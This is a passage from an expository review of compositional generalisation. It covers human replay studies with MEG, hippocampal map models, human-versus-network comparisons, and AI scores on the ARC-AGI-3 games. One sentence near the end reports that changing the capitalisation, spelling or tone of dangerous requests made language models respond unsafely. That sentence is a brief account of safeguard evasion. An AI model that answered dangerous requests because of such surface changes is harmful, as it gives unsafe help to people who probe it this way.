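2. They apply the decoders to a period of rest or thought. This gives a score for each picture at every moment, showing how closely the activity resembles the response to that picture.
3. They choose a time lag, such as 40 milliseconds, and estimate how well each picture's score predicts every other picture's score after that lag.
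4. They check whether the strongest predictions follow the expected order, then shuffle the pictures' labels many times to find out how good a match chance would produce.

The third step is a regression,

X(t + Δt) = X(t) β,

where X(t) contains the scores at time t and β is a table of weights. With four pictures and the expected order A, B, C, D, the table has 16 weights. Suppose the three for A to B, B to C and C to D average 0.05. Three others describe the reverse order, four describe a picture predicting itself, and the remaining six average 0.01. The evidence for forward replay is then 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Researchers repeat the calculation for many lags and correct for the number they try.

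The basic method averages over the whole recording and adds up evidence for separate steps. If A led to B in the first minute and B led to C in the fourth, it would still count both towards the sequence. An extra test can check whether A, B and C follow one another at equal intervals more often than the separate pairs would predict.

### Putting pictures into an unseen order

In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) used an early form of this method to test whether replay follows the order of experience or a learned rule. On the first day, people learned to unscramble eight pictures into two sequences of four. On the second day, they saw eight new pictures scrambled in the same way, then rested for five minutes.

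In the stricter of two studies, with 22 people in the main analysis, people might see the true sequences WXYZ and W′X′Y′Z′ as Z′ X Y′ Y and then Z W′ W X′. Within each group, no picture came directly before its true successor, so people couldn't learn the right order by linking neighbours. During the rest, they nevertheless replayed the pictures in the order the rule implied, about 40 milliseconds apart. The researchers found no evidence of replay in the order people had seen. In the other study, the researchers also found replay of all four pictures in sequence, which replay of separate pairs could not explain.

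Liu and colleagues then looked for signals that represented a picture's position in its sequence rather than its identity. They trained a decoder to recognise "third in its sequence" using one of the two third pictures, then tested it on the other. The decoder identified the correct position 33% of the time, against 25% by chance. A similar decoder identified the correct sequence 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. During rest, both kinds of signal tended to appear about 50 milliseconds before the signal for the picture itself.

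The position signals also ran from fourth to first before people had seen any of the second day's pictures. This looks like a template whose slots were active but still empty. When the new pictures arrived, the brain only had to attach each one to a slot. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also interpret the result this way.

Liu and colleagues found no relation between how strongly people replayed the sequences and how well they had learned them. They suggest that people knew the sequences too well for differences to show, since everyone could write them down correctly at the end.

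### Candidate solutions to a puzzle

*Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* (Schwartenbeck, Baram and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which people had to work out how building blocks fitted together to make a silhouette. The MEG version had 20 participants and four blocks. Each silhouette contained three of the blocks, always including one particular block. People had 3.5 seconds to find the arrangement before answering a question about it.

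At first, replay linked the constant block with each of the other three, including the one missing from the silhouette. Replay between the other two blocks in the silhouette also became more common than replay involving the missing one. From about 1.6 seconds until the end, the sequences leading to the constant block came only from a block attached to it. Schwartenbeck and colleagues conclude that the brain tries out a possible arrangement in each sequence and gradually discards the wrong ones.

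The narrowing towards the correct answer is clear in the data, but the order of the first two stages isn't. Links to the constant block were detectable from about 0.2 to 1.6 seconds, and links between the other two blocks from about 0.3 to 1.7 seconds. Each measurement averaged over a second, so a difference of 0.1 seconds is weak evidence of which stage came first.

The arrangements changed from puzzle to puzzle, since the constant block could be in the middle or at one end, which goes beyond four fixed positions in a list. But the decoders identified only the blocks, and a sequence of "brick, wood" does not show whether the brick block was above the wooden one or beside it. The replay results therefore lack the role signals that the theory requires.

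Better evidence of roles came from a separate fMRI experiment with 30 people. Write WX for block W on top of block X. If the brain represents an arrangement as the sum of each block in its position, then

WX − YX + YZ = WZ,

because X at the bottom cancels out, as does Y on top. This leaves W on top and Z at the bottom. The researchers did this calculation with patterns of brain activity. In the medial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus, the result resembled the pattern for WZ more than the pattern for ZW. Both arrangements contain the same two blocks, so the areas must distinguish their positions, as tensor products would. This kind of scan is far too slow to show whether the positions occur in fast sequences.

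### New mental programs

Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with programs in replay*, looked for items, roles and results in the same sequences. Their experiment took three days:

- On day 1, people learned which of 12 objects could follow which. Some objects had one possible successor and others had two.
- On day 2, they learned an operation for each object. The operations applied to a cartoon face with a hat (crown or fedora), a shape (round or spiky) and limbs (hands or feet). A swap changed one of these features. A branch left the face alone and used one feature to choose the next object.
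- On day 3, in the scanner, they saw a starting object and a face and had up to 20 seconds to run the program in their heads.

A program adapted from their examples might start with the newspaper and a spiky face with a crown and feet:

| Object | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | swap hat | the crown becomes a fedora; go to the spaceship |
| Spaceship | branch on hat | the hat is a fedora, so go to the piano (a crown would lead to the key) |
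| Piano | swap shape | the spiky face becomes round; stop |

This task tests rule composition much better than most tasks neuroscientists have used. The branch depends on the hat that the first step produced, so someone who skips that step ends up at the key.

People seemed to be running the programs. They answered less accurately and more slowly when a program had four operations instead of three. Extra branches made questions about the objects harder, and extra swaps made questions about the face harder.

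The 29 people in the analysis replayed the objects on the correct path in sequence, about 80 milliseconds apart. This replay appeared only on trials that they later answered correctly. Only the less accurate half of the group also replayed incorrect paths.

Each object was also followed by signals for its operation. The type of operation, swap or branch, appeared after 10 to 30 milliseconds, and the feature it used, such as the hat, after about 60. The decoders had learned these signals from other objects, so they could not have relied only on an object's appearance. About 110 to 120 milliseconds after an object and a swap, the signal for the face's new feature became stronger than the signal for its old one. Branches, which don't change the face, had no such effect.

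This is the most complete set of results for the theory so far, but three details of the experiment leave room for simpler explanations.

The newspaper always meant "swap hat", so it may have brought that operation to mind because the two were associated in memory. Bindings have to be reversible, so a stronger test would have the newspaper mean a swap in one program and a branch in another. The same limitation applies to Liu and colleagues' pictures, each of which had only one position.

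People had also practised every link between objects on day 1 and judged whether longer chains of these links were possible, so the replayed steps were familiar even though the programs were new. In this respect the experiment was less demanding than Liu and colleagues' stricter study, where people never saw the correct neighbours together.

Finally, the sequences mostly ran backwards, from later objects to earlier ones, but a program has to run forwards because the spaceship's branch depends on the newspaper's result. Veselic and colleagues point out that backward replay in rodents often follows a path the animal has just taken, probably to strengthen the memory of it. Some of the replay in people may similarly review steps they had already worked out by other means.

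### How much can these recordings show?

The signals in these experiments are faint. Veselic and colleagues' operation decoders were only 1 to 2 percentage points better than chance when tested on known operations. To check that this was enough, they simulated recordings with artificial noise, inserted 50 events into each trial and were able to detect them. Real trials lasted at most 20 seconds, so 50 events per trial is at least 150 a minute.

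Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, suggest that such simulations are too optimistic. They taught people links between ten pictures, then recorded their brain activity during eight minutes of rest. The decoders recognised the pictures well during training, but there was no sign of replay in the 21 people they analysed.

To find out how much replay they could have missed, the researchers inserted artificial replay into recordings made before people had seen any pictures. Replay had to occur about 80 times a minute to pass the method's more lenient threshold and 130 times to pass the stricter one. With artificial noise instead of real recordings, 13 events a minute were enough. Studies with electrodes inside the human brain have found only about 1.5 to 4 ripples a minute during rest. The comparison is rough, because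 one ripple can contain several items and replay may be denser when people are solving a problem.

An insensitive method explains why a study finds no replay, but doesn't by itself explain why several others found evidence of it. It does make their results less secure, especially since Kern and colleagues also found that scores drifted up and down when there was no replay to detect. Part of this drift seemed to follow the brain's natural rhythm of about ten cycles per second, even after the standard correction for it. The differences in drift between people were larger than the effect of adding replay. Even in an extreme case, where the best performers had no replay at all, reliably detecting a relation between replay and memory would have taken about 160 participants, while studies of this kind usually have 20 to 40.

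This problem is less likely to affect the link to correct answers that Veselic and colleagues found, because that analysis compares trials within the same people. It is more likely to affect their comparison between more and less accurate people, although they found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Schwartenbeck and colleagues' data.

The findings also vary in ways that the theory doesn't predict. Sequences ran forwards at 40 milliseconds in one experiment and mostly backwards at 80 in another. Role signals came before the item in Liu and colleagues' study and after it in Veselic and colleagues'. Both orders may make sense, since a position can help to recall a picture and a picture can help to recall an operation, but a theory that allows either is hard to refute.

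It is also uncertain whether MEG detects the same thing as recordings from rats. Liu and colleagues and Veselic and colleagues traced some high-frequency activity to the hippocampus, but they estimated its source from outside the head, and the decoders probably rely mainly on the cortex. *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex* provides more direct evidence of human replay, from electrodes in two people who napped before and after a game. The firing patterns of a sequence they had repeated many times became more common in the second nap. This is evidence for replay of a practised sequence, not of a new combination.

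Replay matters for learning in rats, which learn a task more slowly when an electrical pulse interrupts their ripples. Nobody had tried to interrupt replay in people when Kurth-Nelson and colleagues set out their theory in 2022. They admit that replay could be a by-product of computations that happen elsewhere.

### Maps made from building blocks

*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (Bakermans, Warren and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise account of what replay might build. The account concerns maps, where researchers can compare a model with recordings from single neurons.

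The cortex next to the hippocampus contains cells that fire when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object, in any room. Other cells do the same for walls or represent position in the room. In the model, hippocampal cells bind these building blocks. One of them might fire only when the animal is in a certain place and the reward is three steps to the east. With five position cells and four reward cells, the model has 20 hippocampal cells, one for each pair, so the binding is a tensor product.

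Here is a small map with a reward in the north-east corner. Each square shows the steps to the reward, with E for east and N for north:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 (north) | 3E | 2E | 1E | reward |
| Row 2 | 3E, 1N | 2E, 1N | 1E, 1N | 1N |
| Row 1 (south) | 3E, 2N | 2E, 2N | 1E, 2N | 2N |

An animal that has learned "in column 3 of row 1, go east" will go the wrong way if the reward moves to column 1 of row 2. If it has instead learned "go in the direction of the reward", it only needs the new entry for its square, which records that the reward is two steps west and one north.

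Now the reward is back, and a wall between columns 3 and 4 blocks rows 2 and 3. From column 3 of row 3, the reward is one step east, but the shortest route goes south around the wall and takes five steps. The model represents the wall by the distance and direction to each of its ends. A network that has learned to get around walls in other rooms can use this information to choose "south" in a room it has never been in.

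Bakermans and colleagues trained networks to choose the best move in randomly arranged rooms and tested them in new ones. Networks given only their position failed when the layout changed, but those given the directions to the walls and reward found their way immediately, even with several walls.

This is real generalisation, because the best move depends on how the walls and the reward are arranged together. But in the version with square grids, the network had one set of inputs for the reward and three for walls. New wall positions were therefore new fillers for existing slots, and there was no slot for a fourth wall.

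### What replay adds to the map

The network can act at once only if the animal already has the right entry for its square. The animal could fill in the map by walking through the whole room and keeping track of the reward, but replay is faster. Replay starts at the reward. An imagined step west changes the position to column 3 of row 3 and the entry to 1E. An imagined step south then changes the position to column 3 of row 2 and the entry to 1E, 1N. The hippocampus stores each position with its entry.

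Going south first and then west leads to the same square and the same entry, so the order of the imagined steps doesn't matter. One imagined visit to each square is enough if the animal keeps track perfectly, and repeated replay averages out any small errors. By contrast, the order matters a lot in a standard learning method that passes value estimates from one square to the next.

The model predicts that a cell should first fire for a distant place during replay and later fire when the animal is there. Bakermans and colleagues published this prediction before testing it on existing recordings from rats that kept returning to a home location for food. After replay at home, cells became more active at the places where they had fired during the replay, including places more than 50 centimetres away. Replay elsewhere did not have this effect. When the home location moved the next day, some cells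 seemed to lose their old response and gain one at the same distance and direction from the new home.

These results come from individual neurons, so they avoid most of the problems with MEG. They are still correlations, since nobody blocked the replay to see whether the new responses would still appear. A second set of recordings, from a maze with doors that became locked, had too few cells to decode replay directly, so they gave weaker support.

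Bakermans and colleagues don't think the hippocampus does all of the brain's composing. They note that people with hippocampal damage can still put words together into sentences. This is a serious problem for any theory in which hippocampal replay assembles every new structure. It fits better with a narrower role for the hippocampus, such as storing new arrangements or working through unfamiliar problems.

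### Chains or nested structures?

None of these experiments shows replay building one structure inside another. Liu and colleagues found lists of four pictures, Schwartenbeck and colleagues found up to three blocks in a row, and Veselic and colleagues' programs were chains of three or four operations. A position signal and a sequence signal together give a kind of address, such as "third item of the second list", but neither list was an item in a larger list.

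The building puzzles came closest to testing this. In the version with nine blocks, large silhouettes often consisted of two smaller shapes, each made of two blocks. People learned to use the smaller shapes as units, choosing them in 60% of their solutions, compared with 49% expected by chance. The researchers found no evidence of this hierarchy in the brain scans. They couldn't look for it in replay because the version with MEG had too few blocks.

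Kurth-Nelson and colleagues suggest that nesting could work if the brain stored a new piece of knowledge produced by replay as a single item, then used that item in another sequence. Some prefrontal neurons respond to particular replay sequences, so they might provide such items within a fraction of a second. This is a conjecture, and the usual method is badly suited to testing it. A decoder trained on A and B separately may not detect a new unit made from both. The basic analysis also can't distinguish several steps chained together from the same steps replayed separately.

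The two readings of "dax zup fep blicket" in the toy language would allow a direct test. If replay only runs through a chain of words, the replayed sequences should look alike for both readings. If it builds the structure, a signal for the intermediate result should appear as a unit before the brain applies the remaining rule. That result is BLUE BLUE BLUE when blicket applies first and BLUE RED when zup does. Researchers would have to train decoders on these intermediate results as well as on the individual words.

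## People and artificial systems on the same new problems

Brain recordings can't yet show how people build nested structures, but researchers can give people and machines the same new problems and compare what they do. The comparison is informative only if the problems are about equally new to both. Griffiths and colleagues call such comparisons "species-fair".

To compare people with artificial systems, experimenters need to give both the same questions, instructions and practice, and to know what else each learner has encountered before. Errors matter as well as scores, because two learners can both get 80% right but fail on different items for different reasons. Griffiths and colleagues would also compare how long people take, how certain they are and how much of a rule they can put into words.

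Lake and Baroni met some of these conditions by giving their network and human participants the same study examples, but the participants could also draw on what they had learned since birth. Although this is hard to avoid with adults, researchers can give a network some of the same background.

### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, built each task from three rules. In the task "both, red, left index", for example, people press a button with the left index finger if two bars, shown one after the other, are both red. Four logic rules like "both", four rules about which feature to attend to and four about which finger to use give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks.

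People practised four tasks that together used each of the 12 rules once. They then got 84.2% right on the other 60 tasks, compared with 87.7% on the practised ones and 25% expected by chance. They did slightly better on new tasks that shared two rules with a practised task (84.9%) than on the other new tasks (83.5%).

Small feedforward networks took the same test after different kinds of preparation:

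| Preparation | All 64 tasks, with none practised | New tasks, after practising four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 29% |
| Single rules | 32% | 58% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% | 87% |
| Single rules and pairs | 92% | not reported |

Four tasks don't contain enough information to solve the others, so the 29% doesn't show a failure to combine rules. If "both" only occurs with "red" and "left index", there is no way to tell which of the three rules has which effect. People didn't have this problem, because they already knew what the words meant. An unprepared network trained on 60 of the 64 tasks got 96% right on the remaining four, but it needed up to 4.2 times as many training examples as the network with both kinds of preparation.

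Networks that had learned every rule separately were barely above chance on tasks with three rules until they had practised a few of those tasks. Training on pairs of rules helped far more, probably because it included practice at combining them. Ramesh and colleagues' transformers had the same difficulty when trained only on single functions.

With the right preparation, a simple network can match people's accuracy on these tasks. But every task consists of a logic rule, a feature and a finger, so one template with three slots covers all 64. The experiment included no tasks with a new structure, such as "both red or neither vertical".

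Ito and colleagues also looked at how people and networks represent the rules. For each of the 16 combinations of feature and finger, they subtracted the activity for "either" from the activity for "both", which gave 16 vectors. Their parallelism score is the average cosine between pairs of these vectors. A score of 1 would mean that changing the logic rule shifts the activity in the same direction whatever the other two rules are.

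As the networks trained, their parallelism scores and their accuracy on new tasks rose together (a correlation of 0.88). Many things change while a network trains, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. In the brain regions with reliable scores, parallelism averaged between 0.15 and 0.29, depending on the kind of rule. The human code was therefore only partly parallel, unless noise in the scans lowered the scores.

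### How the order of training matters

In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) didn't tell people the rule. People saw a coloured shape and had to drag a cartoon pirate to the right place in a circular arena. On the grid map, one feature determined the column and the other the row. On the polar map, one determined the distance from the centre and the other the direction.

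The 25 cues combined five colours with five shapes. In each of 14 blocks, people learned the places for nine cues with feedback, then had to place the other 16 without it. Some people saw all five shapes in one colour and then one shape in all five colours (or the reverse), so only one feature changed at a time. Others saw cues from the diagonals of the colour-by-shape grid, where both features changed at once.

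The table shows how many learners generalised, meaning that their answers to new cues in the second half fitted the correct rule better than random placement:

| Map | What changed during training | People | Ordinary networks | Networks with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | one feature at a time | 73% | 0% | 83% |
| Grid | both features | 34% | 39% | 52% |
| Polar | one feature at a time | 84% | 0% | 90% |
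| Polar | both features | 70% | 0% | 14% |

People benefited from seeing one feature change at a time, although this was less certain on the polar map. Ordinary networks didn't benefit, and when both features changed at once on the grid, they generalised slightly more often than people did.

A second experiment changed only the order of the nine training cues. On the grid, 81% of people generalised when the cues for one feature came before those for the other, but 60% did when the cues came in random order. On the polar map, the figures were 92% and 80%. Ordinary networks did poorly in either order.

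Across both experiments, 72% of people and 11% of ordinary networks generalised. The human figure excludes 127 of the 605 participants, who hadn't learned the training cues well enough. If none of them would have generalised, the human rate would be 57%. One template, "column from colour, row from shape", solves every new item in this task.

The ordinary networks failed even though Dekker and colleagues had given them the right kinds of movement. Each network could move the pirate sideways, up and down, outwards and around the centre. Moving either up or outwards can reach a point straight above the centre, so many combinations of movements fit the nine training cues, and most of them give wrong answers for the other 16. People evidently have some preference that leads them to the right combination more often.

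To imitate this preference, Dekker and colleagues added gates to the network's connections. Each gate opens when its input and output change together from one trial to the next. For example, if only the colour changes and the correct place moves sideways, the gate from colour to sideways movement opens. With these gates, the networks generalised about as often as people when one feature changed at a time. They still did much worse than people on the polar map when both features changed, so people must have some other way of learning the rule. Dekker and colleagues suggest that this may involve memory for individual trials.

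Order affects how people learn other kinds of rules too. According to *Bootstrapping compositional generalization with cache-and-reuse* (2023), people build complex concepts out of ones they have already learned, and seeing the same evidence in a different order can lead them to different beliefs. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) compares people with neural networks on the same artificial languages and finds that both did better with the more compositional ones.

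Failure after one course of training is weak evidence that a network or a person lacks an ability.

### Games without instructions

A person also starts with some expectations about what the parts of a problem are. Griffiths and colleagues cite evidence that babies are inclined to recognise and track objects and to infer what causes what. These inclinations would help a learner find the parts of an unfamiliar scene, but they are not evidence that babies know how to combine those parts.

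The ARC Prize Foundation tried to build a test that requires little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as lasting objects, inside and outside, gravity, and agents with goals. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's 135 small computer games, which contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and is not told the rules or the goal. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and the option of selecting a square.

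The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic controls. Later levels become increasingly difficult by combining the mechanics the player has discovered (*Schema*, 2026). In the game tu93, for example, a player who understands the maze, the guards and the moving patrols separately still has to find a route that works with all of them at once.

This is closer to composing rules than to filling slots, because one rule's effect can change what another rule does next. But the games don't separate the kinds of novelty as a toy language can. A later level may have a new arrangement of objects, a new combination of rules and a longer solution, and the score doesn't show which of these was difficult.

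The designers checked that the games differ. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. A player therefore can't carry a ready-made solution from one game to the next, but has to reuse discoveries within each game.

### What the scores mean

In March 2026, people had solved 100% of the games and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. These figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. The model's figure measures how efficiently it played. If a typical successful person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, its score for the level is

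(h / a)²,

with a cap for very fast solutions. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more.

Individual people often failed to complete ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, and 145 of those attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the 12 who tried another did.

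Even so, the difference between the measures can't explain the models' low scores in March. A model that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a typical person, would score about 5% if each game had six levels. The models scored far below that.

Artificial systems caught up with people within six months. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from an adapted setup.

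### A limit of memory

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it decides to write down. On the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, in compressed form when the game is long. These are GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
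| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More memory removed GPT-6 Astra's errors without further teaching, so its low scores on the standard setup don't show that it can't work out the rules or combine them. The same test applies in the dispute about competence and performance.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's model, while OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that commercial developers adapt such setups to each model's features and quirks. The standard setup is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but the adapted one seems fairer for comparing them with people, because it lets a model keep its thoughts from one move to the next, as people do.

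The comparison was otherwise careful. People and models received the same instructions and a single attempt at each game, and neither was told that it was an ARC test. On the adapted setup, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

This doesn't necessarily mean it learns twice as fast. Only actions count, so a model can think for any length of time before each one. People had 90 minutes for about nine games and earned $5 for each game they completed, however many actions they took, so they had good reason to try things out instead of planning every move.

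The comparison is weakest on training data. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' models were trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended this. For example, Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' code for colours without being given it. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of training less useful. But outsiders don't know what GPT-6 Astra was trained on. If it was trained on thousands of generated games, its success would resemble that of Lake and Baroni's network, which was tested on new languages of a familiar kind.

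Some of the other systems are easier to inspect. Faisal reports that the winner of a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and that all the winning systems are open source and can run offline. Researchers could use them to find out which rules a system has inferred. They could also compare the systems' errors with people's, using the 342 move-by-move recordings of people playing that ARC Prize has published.

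### New proofs of old problems

The games have solutions that someone designed, but open problems in mathematics have no known solution that a model could have memorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model helped to solve long-standing problems before its release.

To the extent that the ideas were the model's own, this is strong evidence of productivity, because no stored list of complete proofs could produce a proof that nobody had written. A long proof nests definitions inside lemmas and lemmas inside theorems, and each step uses the results of earlier ones. GPT-2 could already write sentences with new structures, but those sentences didn't have to be true. In a proof, a single wrong combination can invalidate everything that depends on it.

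A successful proof is weaker evidence of systematicity, which concerns how abilities are related, because it doesn't show whether the model could also solve easier related problems. A model can also make many attempts and use a proof checker to discard the bad ones, so the finished proof doesn't show how reliably it combines ideas. Nor do the proofs show that models think as people do. Hardly anyone could have found these proofs, but that doesn't show that most people can't combine ideas.

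### Changing the words or symbols

Tests of systematicity therefore need to change a problem slightly and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. Griffiths and colleagues report that changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request can make language models respond unsafely, and they describe this behaviour as more piecemeal than systematic. But their examples date from 2025 or earlier, before the models that solved ARC-AGI-3, so the examples are poor evidence about current models.

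The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its abilities are. The two ARC-AGI-3 setups show that a model's surroundings can still change its score by more than 30 points. But those setups differed in memory, so they give little evidence about how changes in wording or symbols would affect the score.

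Someone with access to the hidden games could test directly whether the model works out the rules from what happens. They could swap the colours, or exchange the effects of two keys, and give each version to a fresh copy of the model. If the model does work out the rules this way, it should need about the same number of actions each time. People should take the same test, since their reasoning also depends on content to some extent.

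### Do networks explain how minds combine ideas?

Griffiths and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind has to solve and the procedure it uses to solve it. They accept that grammar and logic describe many of the problems well. But they argue that people's behaviour no longer shows that the procedure is symbolic too, because neural networks now behave in similar ways. In their view, networks provide an increasingly complete account of how minds and brains approximate symbol systems.

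The results on ARC-AGI-3 came after their article and strengthen this argument, because inferring unfamiliar rules from a little experience and then combining them had seemed to require built-in symbols.

But GPT-6 Astra also used symbols of its own. ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a plan involving movable arms. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, considers this a vindication. The finding also fits Griffiths and colleagues' view, because a neural network wrote the notes and acted on them. A person who does long multiplication on paper also relies on written symbols, but this doesn't settle whether there are symbols in the person's head.

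For critics such as Goodale and Mascarenhas, matching behaviour still doesn't explain why related abilities go together, however difficult the test.

Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, combined a small transformer with a store of explicit rules that contain variables. The transformer breaks a command down one level at a time, and the rest of the system records what each variable stands for. The system scored above 99% on every SCAN split they tested. The rules explain how it generalises: it can handle "jump twice" as well as "walk twice" because one rule covers both. But the researchers built in the variables and the procedure for applying rules, so the system doesn't explain how a learner could acquire them.

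With ordinary language models, researchers have to look for such structure inside the network, and what they find may not match the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested whether models correctly infer, for example, that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant isn't a small animal. It used small models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't measure what current ones can do. On one task about whether adding an adjective preserves a sentence's truth, a version of Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100 before it was tuned to follow instructions and 18 afterwards. Yet the information needed for the answers remained readable from the models' internal activity across such versions. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the structure is missing, but showing that the model uses the readable information would take experiments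 like patching.

Griffiths and colleagues agree that researchers need to understand these mechanisms. They make a strong argument against inferring symbols in the brain from behaviour alone. The argument doesn't rule out such symbols, since a network may have learned to implement a symbol system, a possibility they leave open.

Griffiths and colleagues point out that the networks show compositional abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. People made all of these, so the networks may explain how a learner can pick up composition from material that already contains it, but not how people came to produce such material.

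Children also learn from other people's language, but from far less of it. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates of 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions of words or pieces of words. When researchers train networks on text with as many words as a child hears, or on video from a child's point of view, the networks don't yet develop strong symbolic abilities. If one did, researchers would learn more from it about how human minds learn to combine ideas than from another perfect score by a large model.
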